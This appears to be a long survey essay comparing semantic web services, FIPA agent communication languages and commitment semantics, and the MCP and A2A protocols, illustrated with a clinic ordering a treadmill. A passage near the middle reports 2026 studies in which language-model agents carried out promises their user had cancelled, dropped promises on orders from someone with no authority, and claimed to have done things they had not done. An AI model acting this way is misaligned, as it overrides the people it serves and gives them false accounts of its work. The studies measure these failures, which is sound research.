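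For *Deployed Semantic Services for the Common User of the Web*, Klusch and Zhing searched the public Web and an archive of scientific papers during 2007 and early 2008 for semantic service descriptions in four formats, including OWL-S and WSMO's language. They found 1,439, but all except 65 belonged to collections made for testing matching software. The same search found about 600 ordinary web service descriptions. Companies may have had more semantic descriptions on internal networks, but Klusch and Zhing had no evidence either way. Some research groups in Asia told them that project rules kept their descriptions private. An agent like Lucy's could have used only the public ones.

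A workshop volume from the same period, *Service Matchmaking and Resource Retrieval in the Semantic Web* (Di Noia, Lara and colleagues, 2007), contains two accounts of the difficulty by people working on it. In one, Agre, Marinova and colleagues list the complexity of OWL-S and WSMO, the lack of standard ontologies for particular fields, immature tools, and the absence of pilot projects that met everyday needs. They had just built tools to hide the complexity, so they had a reason to stress it, but even perfect tools would not have supplied the missing ontologies or pilot projects.

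Kopecký, Simperl and Fensel argue in the same volume that many services cannot feasibly be described in full. A hotel with 30 rooms that takes bookings a year ahead has almost 11,000 combinations of room and night, and availability changes with every booking. An online shop may have more than a million products. They propose that the agent use a general description to find the hotel, then query the hotel's program for free rooms. This is sensible, but the agent and the hotel must still use "free" and "night" in the same sense.

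Patrick Durusau, a long-time editor of document standards, argues in *I Know Why The Semantic Web Failed* (2025) that people prefer the names they already know, but that the semantic web invited them to create new identifiers, at their own expense, for things that already had names.

This evidence shows that descriptions took a lot of work to write and were rare, but it doesn't prove that the work was the decisive problem. If no agents were reading service descriptions, firms might not have written even easy ones. The public registry's dead entries suggest this, since registration was free. Firms had little incentive to write descriptions, and the effort that semantic ones required reduced it much further.

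### Identity, drift and markup that breaks the rules

Ontologies that people did use could break in other ways, such as through statements of identity. `owl:sameAs` means that two identifiers refer to one thing, so whatever is true of one is true of the other. This is much stricter than schema.org's `sameAs`. Publishers often need something weaker than identity, for example to connect a city with its metropolitan area, or a book with one of its editions. *When owl:sameAs Isn't the Same* (Halpin, Hayes and colleagues, 2010) examines a random sample of `owl:sameAs` statements and argues that the relation is too strong for many of its uses.

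A single wrong identity statement can do a lot of damage. Suppose the physiotherapist Dr. Hartman has identifiers in five databases, and an eye surgeon of the same name has identifiers in four others. Correct `owl:sameAs` statements already connect the five and the four. Then one careless statement connects a physiotherapist's identifier to a surgeon's. Identity carries over from link to link, so the reasoner now treats all nine as one person and accepts 5 × 4 = 20 false pairs. The definition of a physio clinic as one that employs a physiotherapist then does the rest:

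`EyeClinic employs Dr. Hartman (surgeon); Dr. Hartman (surgeon) = Dr. Hartman (physiotherapist) ⇒ EyeClinic is a PhysioClinic`

An agent might now send Lucy's mother to the eye clinic for her therapy, and an insurer's program might approve the visit. The error may be in a database that neither the agent's user nor the clinic has heard of, even though nothing the clinic wrote was false.

A simpler application could treat the same statement as a "see also" link. It would show one wrong link on one doctor's page, and a visitor would probably notice that the other doctor is a surgeon. The application would also get much less information from the correct links.

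One advantage of formal logic is that the reasoner can detect contradictions, which the simpler application never would. For example, it can flag someone listed as both an eye surgeon and a physiotherapist if the ontology states that nobody is both. But in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so someone has to find and remove the bad statement before the reasoner's conclusions are useful again. That is manageable in a single database with one owner, but much harder across nine databases with different owners.

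Vocabularies also change after people have started using them. Meusel and colleagues compared schema.org's releases with the markup in their three web crawls. Schema.org had replaced 32 properties, often by making a plural name singular, as when blogPosts became blogPost. By the 2014 crawl, use of 29 of the old properties had fallen relative to schema.org markup overall, but only nine of the replacements had clearly grown faster than that markup. Some hotel and travel sites, including Marriott's, were still using the superseded property "map". A program that knows only one of the names will miss the sites that use the other.

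The same revision extended the permitted uses of properties in 119 cases and withdrew nine, and any withdrawal can invalidate markup that its publisher hasn't changed. These figures count only changes to the written definitions, so they would miss a gradual shift in usage, such as shops starting to use "delivery date" for the day of dispatch.

Publishers also broke the rules that were in force. Meusel and colleagues count some violations but don't give an overall error rate. In 2012, 255 of 29,413 sites gave an organization a brand, which schema.org did not yet allow. In 2013, 551 of 399,139 sites used a property called "currency" that did not officially exist. Both are under 1% of sites, and schema.org later accepted both uses, so these publishers were arguably ahead of the standard. But Meusel and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis showing that sites in the 2013 crawl mostly misused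 the classes for places and postal addresses.

The search engines tolerated a good deal of untidy markup, and a strict schema checker would have rejected the page. A reasoner would instead draw conclusions from the markup. If an ontology states that "brand" applies to products, RDF Schema and OWL treat this as an inference rule, so a reasoner that finds an organization with a brand concludes that the organization is a product. If the ontology also says that every product has a manufacturer, the reasoner may then infer that the organization has one.

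### Where curated ontologies hold up

The Gene Ontology is a good counterexample to the claim that formal vocabularies never work. The field that uses it also pays its curators, so writing definitions is part of their job rather than unpaid work for strangers.

Other conditions help too. A gene product's function in a cell stays the same even if biologists revise their account of it, whereas a hotel's free rooms change all day. Curators can look up the evidence for an annotation in a published paper, but nobody outside a shop can look up what its staff mean by "delivery date". The usual reader is a biologist who treats the results as leads to investigate and may notice if a term looks wrong. If an agent has already charged a card and booked a fitter, nobody has that chance to catch the error first.

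Commercial services can meet some of these conditions. A large retailer could define "delivery date" in its contracts, check when goods arrive, and fine suppliers who use the term differently. It would also benefit directly from writing the definition. Semantic web services were supposed to connect firms that had no such contract, and none of them had both the authority to define a term and a reason to pay for the work.

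## Could an outsider check messages in the earlier agent languages?

In the 1990s, researchers designed common languages for agents and tried to define exactly what each kind of message meant. If an outsider could tell when an agent had misused such a language, two firms with no contract between them could more easily rely on each other's agents. Checking a message's form was easy, but the official meanings depended on what the sender believed, and nobody knew how to establish that for an ordinary program.

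### A message about a delivery date

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of a US defence research programme around 1990. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, issued the FIPA Agent Communication Language (FIPA ACL) in 1997. By January 2000, FIPA had 56 members in 17 countries. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) describes FIPA ACL as almost identical to KQML in concepts and syntax.

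Both languages build on speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats speaking as action. *Agent Communication* (Chopra and Singh, 2012) gives the example of the proposition "the door is open", which a speaker can state, request or promise. Agent languages therefore separate a message's content from its *performative*, which names the kind of act.

Suppose the shop that sold the clinic a treadmill reports the delivery date. In FIPA's notation, the message might be:

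```
(inform
  :sender (agent-identifier :name shop)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name clinic))
  :content ((= (delivery-date order17) "12 June"))
  :language FIPA-SL
  :ontology retail)
```

The performative is `inform`, one of 22 acts in the library that FIPA (2000) published. The content is the proposition that order 17's delivery date is 12 June. The `:language` field names the notation the content is written in. Here it is FIPA's own logic, but agents could use others, such as the programming language Prolog. The `:ontology` field names the vocabulary that defines "delivery-date".

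The field only names the ontology. If the clinic's agent doesn't recognize the "retail" ontology, it can reply with `not-understood`, an act that every FIPA-compliant agent had to support. The reply includes a reason, although FIPA warned that the other agent might not understand the reason either. If the clinic uses a different ontology, the field reveals the mismatch but doesn't help with translation. And if both firms use "retail", but the shop means the day of dispatch and the clinic means the day of arrival, the message is valid but the fitter still comes two days before the delivery.

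### What an honest "inform" requires

FIPA defined each act in a logic of belief and intention. An agent *i* may inform an agent *j* of a proposition φ only if this precondition holds:

`B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)`

`B_i φ` means that *i* believes φ. `Bif_j φ` means that *j* believes either φ or its negation, and `Uif_j φ` means that *j* is unsure but leans one way. So the shop must believe that the date is 12 June, and it must not believe that the clinic already has a view on this. The message is meant to make the clinic believe the date too, but whether it does depends on how far the clinic trusts the shop.

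The second half of the precondition is awkward because it forbids a shop from repeating an agreed date to confirm it, since the shop knows that the clinic already has the date. In *A Formal Framework for Agent Interaction Semantics*, Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings propose dropping this half and keeping the sincerity condition. They regard the ban on redundant messages as a convention of human conversation that agents need not follow.

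FIPA defined most of its other acts in terms of `inform`. In one of its examples, a robot agrees to deliver a box. Formally, the robot informs the requester that it intends to deliver it once a certain condition holds. The agreement is a report of the robot's present intention. If the robot is sincere when it agrees but drops the plan an hour later, it hasn't violated the definition of `agree`.

### The conformance problem

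In 1998 Michael Wooldridge posed what he called the conformance testing problem, which is to decide whether a given program respects a communication language's meaning whenever it communicates. Wooldridge (1999) points out in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* that testing the syntax is trivial. A short program can check that the shop's message has balanced brackets and a known performative, but testing the meaning requires showing that the shop's program believes the date.

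Suppose the shop's agent is an old stock-control program with a wrapper that turns its output into FIPA messages. Vieira and colleagues use a wrapped program like this to explain the difficulty. The program might store the date in a table, calculate it from the carrier's timetable whenever someone asks, or have 12 June in one table and 13 June in another. Nobody had a principled way to decide which of these states counted as believing that the date is 12 June, even with the source code, so the shop's own programmers could not have shown that their agent complied.

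Wooldridge replaced belief with a notion of knowledge from the theory of distributed computing. A program's state consists of the values of its variables and the point it has reached in its code. The program *knows* a proposition if the proposition is true at every moment when the program is in that same state. The rule for `inform` is then:

`do_i(inform_ij φ) ⇒ K_i φ`

In words, if *i* informs *j* of φ, then *i* knows φ. To test this, a checker translates the programs into a logical theory of everything they can do. It adds rules such as "a program knows the values of its own variables", then tries to prove that the sender knows the content of each `inform` when it sends it.

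Wooldridge's example is an eight-line program that sets x to 5 and promises not to announce that x is greater than 6 until x equals 7. It then adds 1 to x until x is greater than 6, and makes the announcement. By then x is 7, so the announcement keeps the promise, and the program's state guarantees that it is true. The code also contains a false announcement, that x is not 5, but an earlier test always makes the program skip that line. A checker with the code can prove that the line never runs, but someone who sees only the messages can't rule out that it will run later.

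So the checker needs the program's source code and, strictly speaking, the code of every other program in the system, because what one program knows depends on what the others can do. Few shops would give their customers that code. Knowledge in this sense must also be true, which is a stricter requirement than sincerity. A program can know its own variables, but a shop cannot know that a treadmill will arrive on 14 June unless the theory includes the carrier and rules out delays. The method suits a designer who controls a whole system much better than it suits firms dealing with each other for the first time.

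Vieira and colleagues found a narrower solution using AgentSpeak, a programming language in which an agent's beliefs are an explicit list, so whether an agent believes something has a definite answer. They acknowledge that their definitions formally apply only to agents written in AgentSpeak.

Paurobally and colleagues say it is debatable whether unverifiable meanings are a fatal flaw, although they don't argue the point. They assume that agents are sincere and trust one another, and prove from their simplified definitions that the contract net, a common procedure for inviting bids and awarding a task, always ends. This result is useful to the procedure's designer, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to check whether an unknown shop is sincere, because the proof assumes sincerity.

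### Commitments instead of beliefs

Munindar Singh proposed defining a message by what it publicly commits someone to. At an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid whatever the bidder was thinking. *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (Singh, 1999) gives each commitment a debtor (who owes something), a creditor (to whom it is owed), and a context (the group or institution within which the commitment holds).

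In this scheme, the sender of a message makes three claims. When the shop informs the clinic of the date, it commits itself to the date being right, to believing the date, and to having grounds for it. When it promises delivery, it commits itself to the delivery happening, to intending it, and to being able to bring it about. An observer can check the first claim in each case against events. The scheme keeps the claims about belief and intention, but Singh accepts that they are of no use in open systems, where nobody can reliably work out what another agent believes. Observers don't need them to identify a breach, because a wrong date breaches the first commitment even if the shop believed it was right.

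An offer is the standard example. Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2013), in *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, define it as a merchant's commitment to deliver goods in return for payment. Suppose the shop offers to deliver the treadmill by 14 June if the clinic pays $900 by 5 June:

| Event | What the shop owes | What the clinic owes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June: shop makes the offer | delivery by 14 June, if paid by 5 June | nothing | the offer |
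| 2 June: clinic accepts | the same | $900 by 5 June | the acceptance |
| 4 June: clinic pays | delivery by 14 June, with no condition left | nothing | bank record |
| 13 June: treadmill arrives | nothing, as the commitment is fulfilled | nothing | delivery receipt |
| *or* 14 June passes without a treadmill | the commitment is breached | nothing | no receipt by the deadline |

The clinic could also release the shop from its commitment before the deadline, which would leave nothing to breach. The shop can't release itself.

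An observer who has the messages, the payment record and the delivery record can fill in this table without seeing either agent's code. The messages have to be authentic, or the shop could deny making the offer. The observer can't tell whether the shop ever intended to deliver, but the clinic doesn't need to prove intent to ask for a refund. Commitments make it possible to establish that the shop didn't deliver, but they don't ensure that it will.

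The word "delivery" is still ambiguous. If the shop hands the treadmill to a carrier on 13 June and it arrives on 16 June, the shop can argue that it met the deadline, and the clinic can argue that it didn't. Even with every record, the observer can't decide who is right. Singh's context could help, since a marketplace might define the term for everyone who trades in it, but someone would have to run the marketplace and write the definition.

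Timing causes another problem. Suppose the shop withdraws its offer while the clinic's payment is on its way. The clinic may conclude that the shop owes it a treadmill, while the shop concludes that it owes nothing. Chopra and colleagues describe such mismatches, and one of them had already worked out rules for commitments that avoid them.

Designers can also check a protocol's rules for timing problems before anyone builds an agent. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) describes a program that does this. In the paper's example, once the buyer has made a request, the buyer can pay and the seller can ship in either order. The program finds 12 complete sequences of sending and receiving messages, and confirms that none leaves the parties stuck or with conflicting data. In a faulty version of the protocol, it finds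 a sequence in which both parties fill in the "paid" field at once. The program tests only the rules, so a seller could still follow good rules badly or never ship.

### FIPA's adoption

FIPA had some early success with developers. JADE, a framework for programming agents, supported its protocols, and FIPA later became part of the IEEE Computer Society, a professional body that also sets standards. But Petrova and colleagues describe A2A as the first credible deployment in three decades that lets agents from different vendors work together, which implies that FIPA's language never did. Their claim is a judgement about the field and isn't based on a count of FIPA systems.

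*Research Directions in Agent Communication* (2013) has nine authors, all specialists in the field. They disagreed about a good deal, including whether commitments were enough on their own, but they agreed that FIPA's semantics was unsuitable for open systems and that meaning had to rest on social concepts instead of mental ones. They also admitted that their field's impact had been "somewhat muted".

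*The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026) blames the problems of earlier agent languages on meanings that nobody could test, heavy ontologies, and a poor fit with the Web, where a server can normally handle each request without remembering earlier ones. *LAP* (2026), which proposes a protocol for laboratory instruments, also raises the testing problem, describing FIPA's mental-state semantics as impractical to implement and verify in production.

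Chopra and Singh point to the fixed list of performatives, whose standard meanings were too broad for most applications. Developers added their own meanings and left them undocumented. Two agents could then exchange valid `propose` messages and disagree about what accepting a proposal involved, which is roughly what the standard was supposed to prevent.

The testing problem probably didn't determine which approaches spread. Schema.org spread even though it has no test for whether a clinic believes its own markup. Commitments removed much of the testing problem but still didn't catch on. Incentives explain both cases better. A search engine rewarded each site that added markup, whereas a shop gained almost nothing from an agent that used FIPA's language until many other firms had one too.

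### Promises by language models

Agents built on language models make promises in ordinary sentences, usually with no performative to mark them as promises. Some recent systems restore formal structure. In *G2CP* (2026), agents coordinate only through formal operations on a graph, and the language defines the commitments that go with those operations. In *GenCoord* (2026), agents that act in a physical or simulated space turn their proposals into commitments, and the software running the agents checks that they fulfill them.

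Two studies from October 2026 apply Singh's definition of a commitment to ordinary chat. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when someone tells an agent not to do what it promised. For example, an assistant in a team's chat channel might promise Alice to book a room once the agenda is final. Alice can cancel the request, as can a person she has named or one the operator's policy authorizes, but a colleague of the same rank can't.

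The researchers ran six models through 1,080 scripted test episodes each. They judged whether a model had kept its promise by checking whether it called the right tool with the right details after the condition was met, so they didn't need to know what the model believed. They used a language model as a judge only to classify the assistant's messages to Alice. That judge, gpt-6.1-sol, was also one of the six models tested.

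The smaller models tended to ignore Alice. Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged her direct cancellation and then booked the room anyway in 69% of runs. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this. But when a colleague with no authority cancelled the promise directly, Qwen3.8-27B dropped it in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. Some of these drops were forgetting, since the two models also dropped 31% and 17%, respectively, of promises that nobody had cancelled.

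Adding a paragraph of policy that said who may cancel raised the share of fully correct responses from 35% to 63% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 50% to 81% for gpt-6.1-sol. It helped gpt-6-luna less, and that model carried out cancelled promises in 49% of runs, up from 21%. Wei and colleagues then had the agents keep a ledger of their commitments, which stopped four of five models from acting on promises that had been released. With both the policy and the ledger, gpt-6-luna was fully correct in 83% of cases, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

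Singh had proposed that an observer keep a record of commitments, and here a similar record helped the agent itself. But an agent's own ledger is weaker evidence for an outsider, because the agent could leave something out. Liu suggests that both parties keep ledgers and countersign important changes. Liu's experiment tests whether a model gives too much weight to the information it receives first, so this proposal remains untested.

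The other study, *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), deals with promises that an agent has no means of keeping. For example, a chatbot says "I'll remind you tomorrow", but it has no scheduler and won't run again until the user writes. An observer tracking the commitment would discover the breach the next day. Tang and colleagues built a checker that identifies the empty promise immediately by checking whether the agent has the tools to keep it and can run later.

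Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were given 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services. With no tools and no description of their set-up, the models failed in 45.9% of responses. They made a promise they couldn't keep in 37.2% and claimed to have already done something they hadn't in 8.7%. The checker was stricter than the human annotators, but the failure rate is still at least 31.5% without the flags they disputed. GPT-6.1 Sol's failure rate was only 4.4%, mostly because it explained what it couldn't do, but it was also the judge.

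This checker needs much less than Wooldridge's. It works from the conversation, a list of tools and a few facts about when the agent runs, without needing the source code or a theory of the model's beliefs. But normally only the operator has those facts. A user who doesn't know whether the chatbot has a scheduler has to wait until tomorrow to see whether it keeps its promise.

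## What do MCP and A2A standardize, and what do they leave to the model?

MCP and A2A standardize the format of the messages that programs exchange, but they leave most of the meaning to ordinary prose. A clinic that offers its booking program through MCP describes it in a sentence or two of English. A language model reads the description and decides whether to use the program, so nobody has to write an ontology first.

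In MCP, the AI application is the *client*, and the program that offers it tools and data is the *server*. In A2A, agents deal with each other but can't see each other's models, tools or plans. An agent may use both protocols, for example by accepting a job through A2A and calling MCP tools to do it. The current version of MCP is named 2026-07-28, after its release date. The maintainers of A2A froze version 1.0 in March 2026, and a single foundation has hosted both protocols since August.

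### One MCP tool call

Suppose Lucy's agent from the 2001 article runs on a language model, and someone has connected it to the MCP server of the Hartman and Strauss clinic. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a definition of each tool, written in the data format JSON:

```
{ "name": "find_free_times",
  "description": "Returns free appointments between two dates.",
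  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from": { "type": "string", "description": "First day, yyyy-mm-dd" },
      "to":   { "type": "string", "description": "Last day, yyyy-mm-dd" } },
    "required": ["from", "to"] } }
```

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the official documentation for these messages, requires the input schema to be valid JSON Schema, a standard notation for schemas. A program can therefore check that a call includes both dates. The description only has to be a readable account of what the tool does. This description, like the clinic's earlier schema, doesn't specify the kind of appointment. The clinic's developer could add the kind in another sentence, but that would only help if the model took it into account.

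The model picks the tool and fills in the dates, and the client sends the call:

```
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: find_free_times

{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_free_times",
    "arguments": { "from": "2026-12-07", "to": "2026-12-11" },
    "_meta": { (protocol version, client's name and capabilities) } } }
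```

Both dates have the type "string", as every input did in Amazon's web service description two decades ago, so "next Tuesday" would also have satisfied the schema. The developer could have written a stricter schema, but MCP also gives the model a way to recover from invalid values. The server can return a result marked as an error, with an explanation in words. One of the documentation's examples begins "Invalid departure date: must be in the future." The client should pass such messages to the model, which can correct the call and try again. Malformed requests and unknown tools produce numbered errors instead, because a model is less likely to be able to fix those.

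If the call succeeds, the result might be:

```
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [ { "type": "text", "text": "Free: 8 Dec 10:00, 10 Dec 15:30" } ],
    "structuredContent": { "times": ["2026-12-08T10:00", "2026-12-10T15:30"] },
    "isError": false } }
```

Here `complete` means only that the server needs nothing more to answer this call. If it does need more, it returns `input_required` with questions, such as a request for the user's confirmation, and the client repeats the call with the answers attached. No field records whether Lucy's mother now has the appointments she needs, so the model has to judge that.

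A server can also publish a schema for its results. The results must then conform to the schema, and clients should check that they do. But the meaning of a valid result can still depend on prose. In the documentation's examples, one weather tool returns the text "72°F", while another returns the number 22.5. The second tool's schema requires a number, but the unit appears only in a description, "Temperature in celsius". A program that checks results against this schema would therefore also accept 72, even if that temperature were in Fahrenheit.

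MCP no longer keeps track of a series of calls. If a shop's server creates a basket, it returns an identifier, and the model has to include that identifier whenever it adds an item. The documentation suggests putting any time limit on the basket in the tool's description, where the model can see it.

MCP is firmer about permission. Servers must control access, and they may show different tools to callers with different authorizations. MCP does not determine whether a permitted call is a good idea, but its documentation recommends that a person always be able to refuse one. To help with that decision, servers can add *annotations*, optional labels for tools that only read data, that may destroy something, or that a client can safely call twice. Annotations are the nearest thing in MCP to OWL-S's effects, but they are much cruder. OWL-S could state that a service charges a particular card,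 while an annotation can only mark a tool as potentially destructive. Clients must distrust annotations unless they trust the server. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, developers had filed five proposals for further annotations by March.

### How good are the descriptions?

The quality of these descriptions matters more than it did for older web services, whose users were programmers with access to tutorials. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), the largest recent study of description quality, examined more than 10,000 MCP servers and found flaws throughout. It sorts them into 18 categories under four headings: accuracy, functionality, completeness and conciseness.

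A count of flaws doesn't show how much harm they do, since a model may guess correctly from a poor description. The researchers therefore also introduced particular flaws into descriptions and measured how use of the tools changed. This is a better test of harm, but it can't establish how often real users get a wrong result.

Even well-described tools can be hard to use together, because MCP only requires tool names to be unique within one server. An application connected to two servers may therefore have two tools named `search`. MCP's documentation advises the application to add a prefix, but warns that server names may also clash. The semantic web's identifiers prevented this kind of collision.

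Agent Cards, the files in which A2A agents describe themselves, are written for a similar reader, so they are likely to have similar flaws. There seems to be no comparable survey showing how common those flaws are.

### One A2A task

Suppose the clinic wants a treadmill, and its agent knows the web domain of a shop that has an A2A agent. The clinic's agent fetches the shop's Agent Card from a fixed location on that domain. Shortened, the card might be:

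```
{ "name": "Treadmill shop",
  "description": "Sells exercise equipment to clinics.",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0",
      "url": (the agent's web address) } ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": false },
  "skills": [
    { "id": "supply", "name": "Supply a treadmill",
      "description": "Takes an order and arranges delivery.",
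      "tags": ["treadmill"],
      "examples": ["Deliver a treadmill by Friday"] } ] }
```

According to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), a client uses the first listed interface that it supports. Full cards also specify how to authenticate. The `capabilities` field is binding in one respect. Because this card doesn't offer push notifications, the shop's agent must answer a request for them with a named error.

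Nothing comparable holds the shop to the `skills` it lists. An agent choosing where to send work reads each skill's description and examples, and Ghumare calls the examples "closer to product copy than to documentation". A2A has no equivalent of Paolucci and colleagues' grading, which was meant to give firms a lower rank if they advertised everything. Version 1.0 supports signed cards, which Microsoft (2026) presents as a way to verify identity. A signature can show that the card came from the shop, but not that the shop can supply a treadmill.

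The clinic's agent then sends its request:

```
A2A-Version: 1.0
Authorization: (the clinic's access token)

{ "message": {
    "role": "ROLE_USER", "messageId": "msg-1",
    "parts": [ { "text":
      "Supply one treadmill for up to $900, delivered by 11 December." } ] } }
```

Each part of an A2A message contains text, file data, a link or structured data. The message has no performative (a label for its purpose, such as requesting or informing), so a shop's agent that receives one has to work out from the wording whether it is an order or a request for a quote.

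The shop's agent can answer with a single message or create a *task* with an identifier and a state. Once received, a task is either submitted or working. It pauses if the agent needs more input or authentication, and ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. A ninth state, unspecified, is a placeholder. The client can check the state at intervals or keep a connection open for updates. Some agents can also send updates to an address the client has registered.

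Ghumare reports that the first request normally doesn't return until the task ends or pauses, which suits a five-second answer better than a twenty-minute job. An undated edition of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the same request to return immediately. Developers working from different texts could therefore disagree about how long a client should wait.

When the shop's agent finishes, it sends an *artifact*, which is whatever the task produced, and a final state:

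```
{ "artifactUpdate": { "taskId": "task-17",
    "artifact": { "parts": [ { "data": { "deliveryDate": "2026-12-09" } } ] } } }

{ "statusUpdate": { "taskId": "task-17",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" } } }
```

Suppose it sends both when a carrier collects the treadmill on 9 December. The treadmill arrives on 11 December, as the clinic asked, but the clinic's agent has already booked a fitter for the 9th. A2A specifies that a completed task is final and that any further message to it produces an error, so the clinic's agent would have to open a new task to ask about the date. But A2A doesn't specify what the shop must have done before its agent declares the task complete.

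Developers can write their own test of whether a task is complete. Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) built the same system on both MCP and A2A for *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*. The system turns an English description into a formal model of a program's objects. One agent drafts the model, a second checks its syntax with a parser, and a third uses a language model to judge whether the draft fits the description. A coordinating agent repeats the cycle until the draft passes both checks or the attempts run out.

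A2A supplied the task states and kept track of the conversation, but was considerably more complex to implement. With MCP, the researchers had to write those parts themselves, though MCP now has an optional extension for long-running tasks that could supply some of them. With either protocol, "done" meant passing the researchers' two checks. The researchers tested only one narrow pattern of cooperation, so their findings on complexity may not apply to other patterns.

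### Three generations compared

The comparison by Polleres and colleagues covers five dimensions. For each one, the table shows what a standard provided and who or what did the rest of the work:

| | Web services | Semantic web services | MCP and A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging | SOAP messages in XML | the same SOAP messages | mostly remote procedure calls in JSON |
| Description | WSDL: operations and message formats | ontologies added inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects | schemas or content types, plus prose |
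| Discovery | people searched UDDI registries | a reasoner matched goals to services | a model chooses among tools that someone has connected |
| Composition | programmers wrote workflows | a planner built the sequence | a model plans, usually from one central agent |
| Mediation | programmers wrote conversions | mediators applied stated rules | a model converts terms and formats as it goes |

Messaging has changed least. In the other rows, the model has taken over work from programmers and reasoners, and it can start from descriptions that take little effort to write. Polleres and colleagues accept that this automates discovery, composition and mediation more than earlier systems ever did, but they argue that it reduces transparency and control. An outsider can't easily inspect why a model chose one of several similar tools, or how it converted one firm's terms into another's.

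For the treadmill order, a WSMO mediator might have held a rule that adds two days to the shop's date. If the rule were wrong, someone could read it and correct it for every later order. A model that adds the two days leaves no rule to correct, and it might not add them next time.

Polleres and colleagues leave open whether models can handle WSMO's other kinds of mediation, including mediation between services that exchange messages differently. MCP and A2A now remove some of these differences by giving a service a standard way to request more information, so two firms no longer have to reconcile their own methods. But the clinic's agent still has to find an order of steps that both the shop and the fitter accept.

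### Finding a service that nobody has connected

Polleres and colleagues also claim that MCP and A2A expect agents to use a fixed set of predefined tools, which makes discovery trivial. They cite the mid-2025 versions, so newer features might have made the claim outdated.

The newest MCP feature of this kind is a request called `server/discover`, which every server must now answer. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* calls this "direct discovery", but the request doesn't help a client find servers, because the client needs a server's address before it can send the request. According to Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026), the reply contains the server's protocol versions and capabilities, and may include prose instructions for the model. The reply should also include the name of the server's software, but the protocol doesn't verify the name, and clients shouldn't rely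 on it for security.

The claim is slightly too strong in other respects. A connected MCP server can add tools and notify its clients, so the set of tools can grow without anyone reconfiguring the agent. A2A goes further by letting an agent fetch a card from any domain it knows. Lucy's agent could try this with every clinic on a list, but it would first have to get the list. The version of A2A that Polleres and colleagues cite already had a fixed location for cards.

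Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), a draft specification from 2026, is meant to supply the list. A publisher puts a catalogue file on its own domain, and search services index the catalogues so that an agent can query them. An entry for the clinic, adapted from a sample by AGNTCY (2026), a project on agent discovery and identity, might include:

```
{ "displayName": "Hartman and Strauss appointments",
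  "type": "application/mcp-server+json",
  "capabilities": ["FindFreeTimes"],
  "representativeQueries": ["physiotherapy appointment this week"] }
```

The sample queries are ordinary phrases a user might type, so matching them is closer to web search than to Paolucci's comparison of classes. The arrangement also resembles schema.org, because the publisher writes something simple on its own site and leaves the harder work to whoever runs the search. The resemblance may not be a coincidence, since R.V. Guha co-wrote both the history of schema.org and the May draft of *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026).

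In its announcement, Google promised support for ARD in its own agent platform "in the coming months" and described a *trust manifest*, a cryptographic way to prove that an agent is authentic. Such proof would help Lucy's agent avoid an impostor using the clinic's name, but not decide whether the clinic is any good.

For ordinary use, the claim by Polleres and colleagues still holds. Hugging Face's *Agentic Resource Discovery* (2026) likewise says that MCP and A2A assume the user already knows which tool or agent is needed. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* describes developers and administrators finding tools by hand, judging whether to trust them, and keeping the connections current. Both companies helped write the specification and had a reason to stress the gap, but MCP's own documentation supports their account. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent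 Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) also found that decentralized discovery was rare among the nine protocols it classified.

Other protocols besides ARD could fill the gap. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, lists several agent protocols, including one from the AGNTCY project, and observes that whoever controls discovery can influence which services agents find. If the search services behind any of these protocols become widely used, the description of a fixed set of tools will go out of date.

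### How new versions broke old software

Many failures in the semantic web came from disagreements about meaning. MCP and A2A have also had failures of a simpler kind, because their maintainers changed the structure of messages while people were using them. The second part of Ghumare's guide, Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, lists the changes since 2025. Some of them affect every message:

| | A2A 0.3 | A2A 1.0 |
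|---|---|---|
| Agent's address in its card | `url` | inside the `supportedInterfaces` list |
| A piece of text | `"kind": "text", "text": "..."` | `"text": "..."` |
| Sender | `user` | `ROLE_USER` |
| Finished task | `completed` | `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` |

In version 0.3 of A2A, a program read the `kind` field to determine whether to expect text, a file or data. In version 1.0, it checks which field is present instead.

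*The A2A 1.0 Milestone* reports a small test of compatibility between old and new versions of A2A. An old and a new client each contacted three servers: an old one, a new one with default settings, and a new one with a compatibility setting switched on. Five of the six pairings worked. When the old client contacted the new server with default settings, it downloaded the Agent Card, found no `url` in the expected place, and stopped with an error before sending a message. The test used the Python library and an agent that only returns a greeting, so it didn't cover long tasks or other programming languages.

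The missing address was elsewhere in the same card. A person would have found it in seconds, and a language model probably would have too, but ordinary code checks the card before any model reads it. A model's ability to understand unfamiliar wording therefore doesn't protect an agent from a change in structure.

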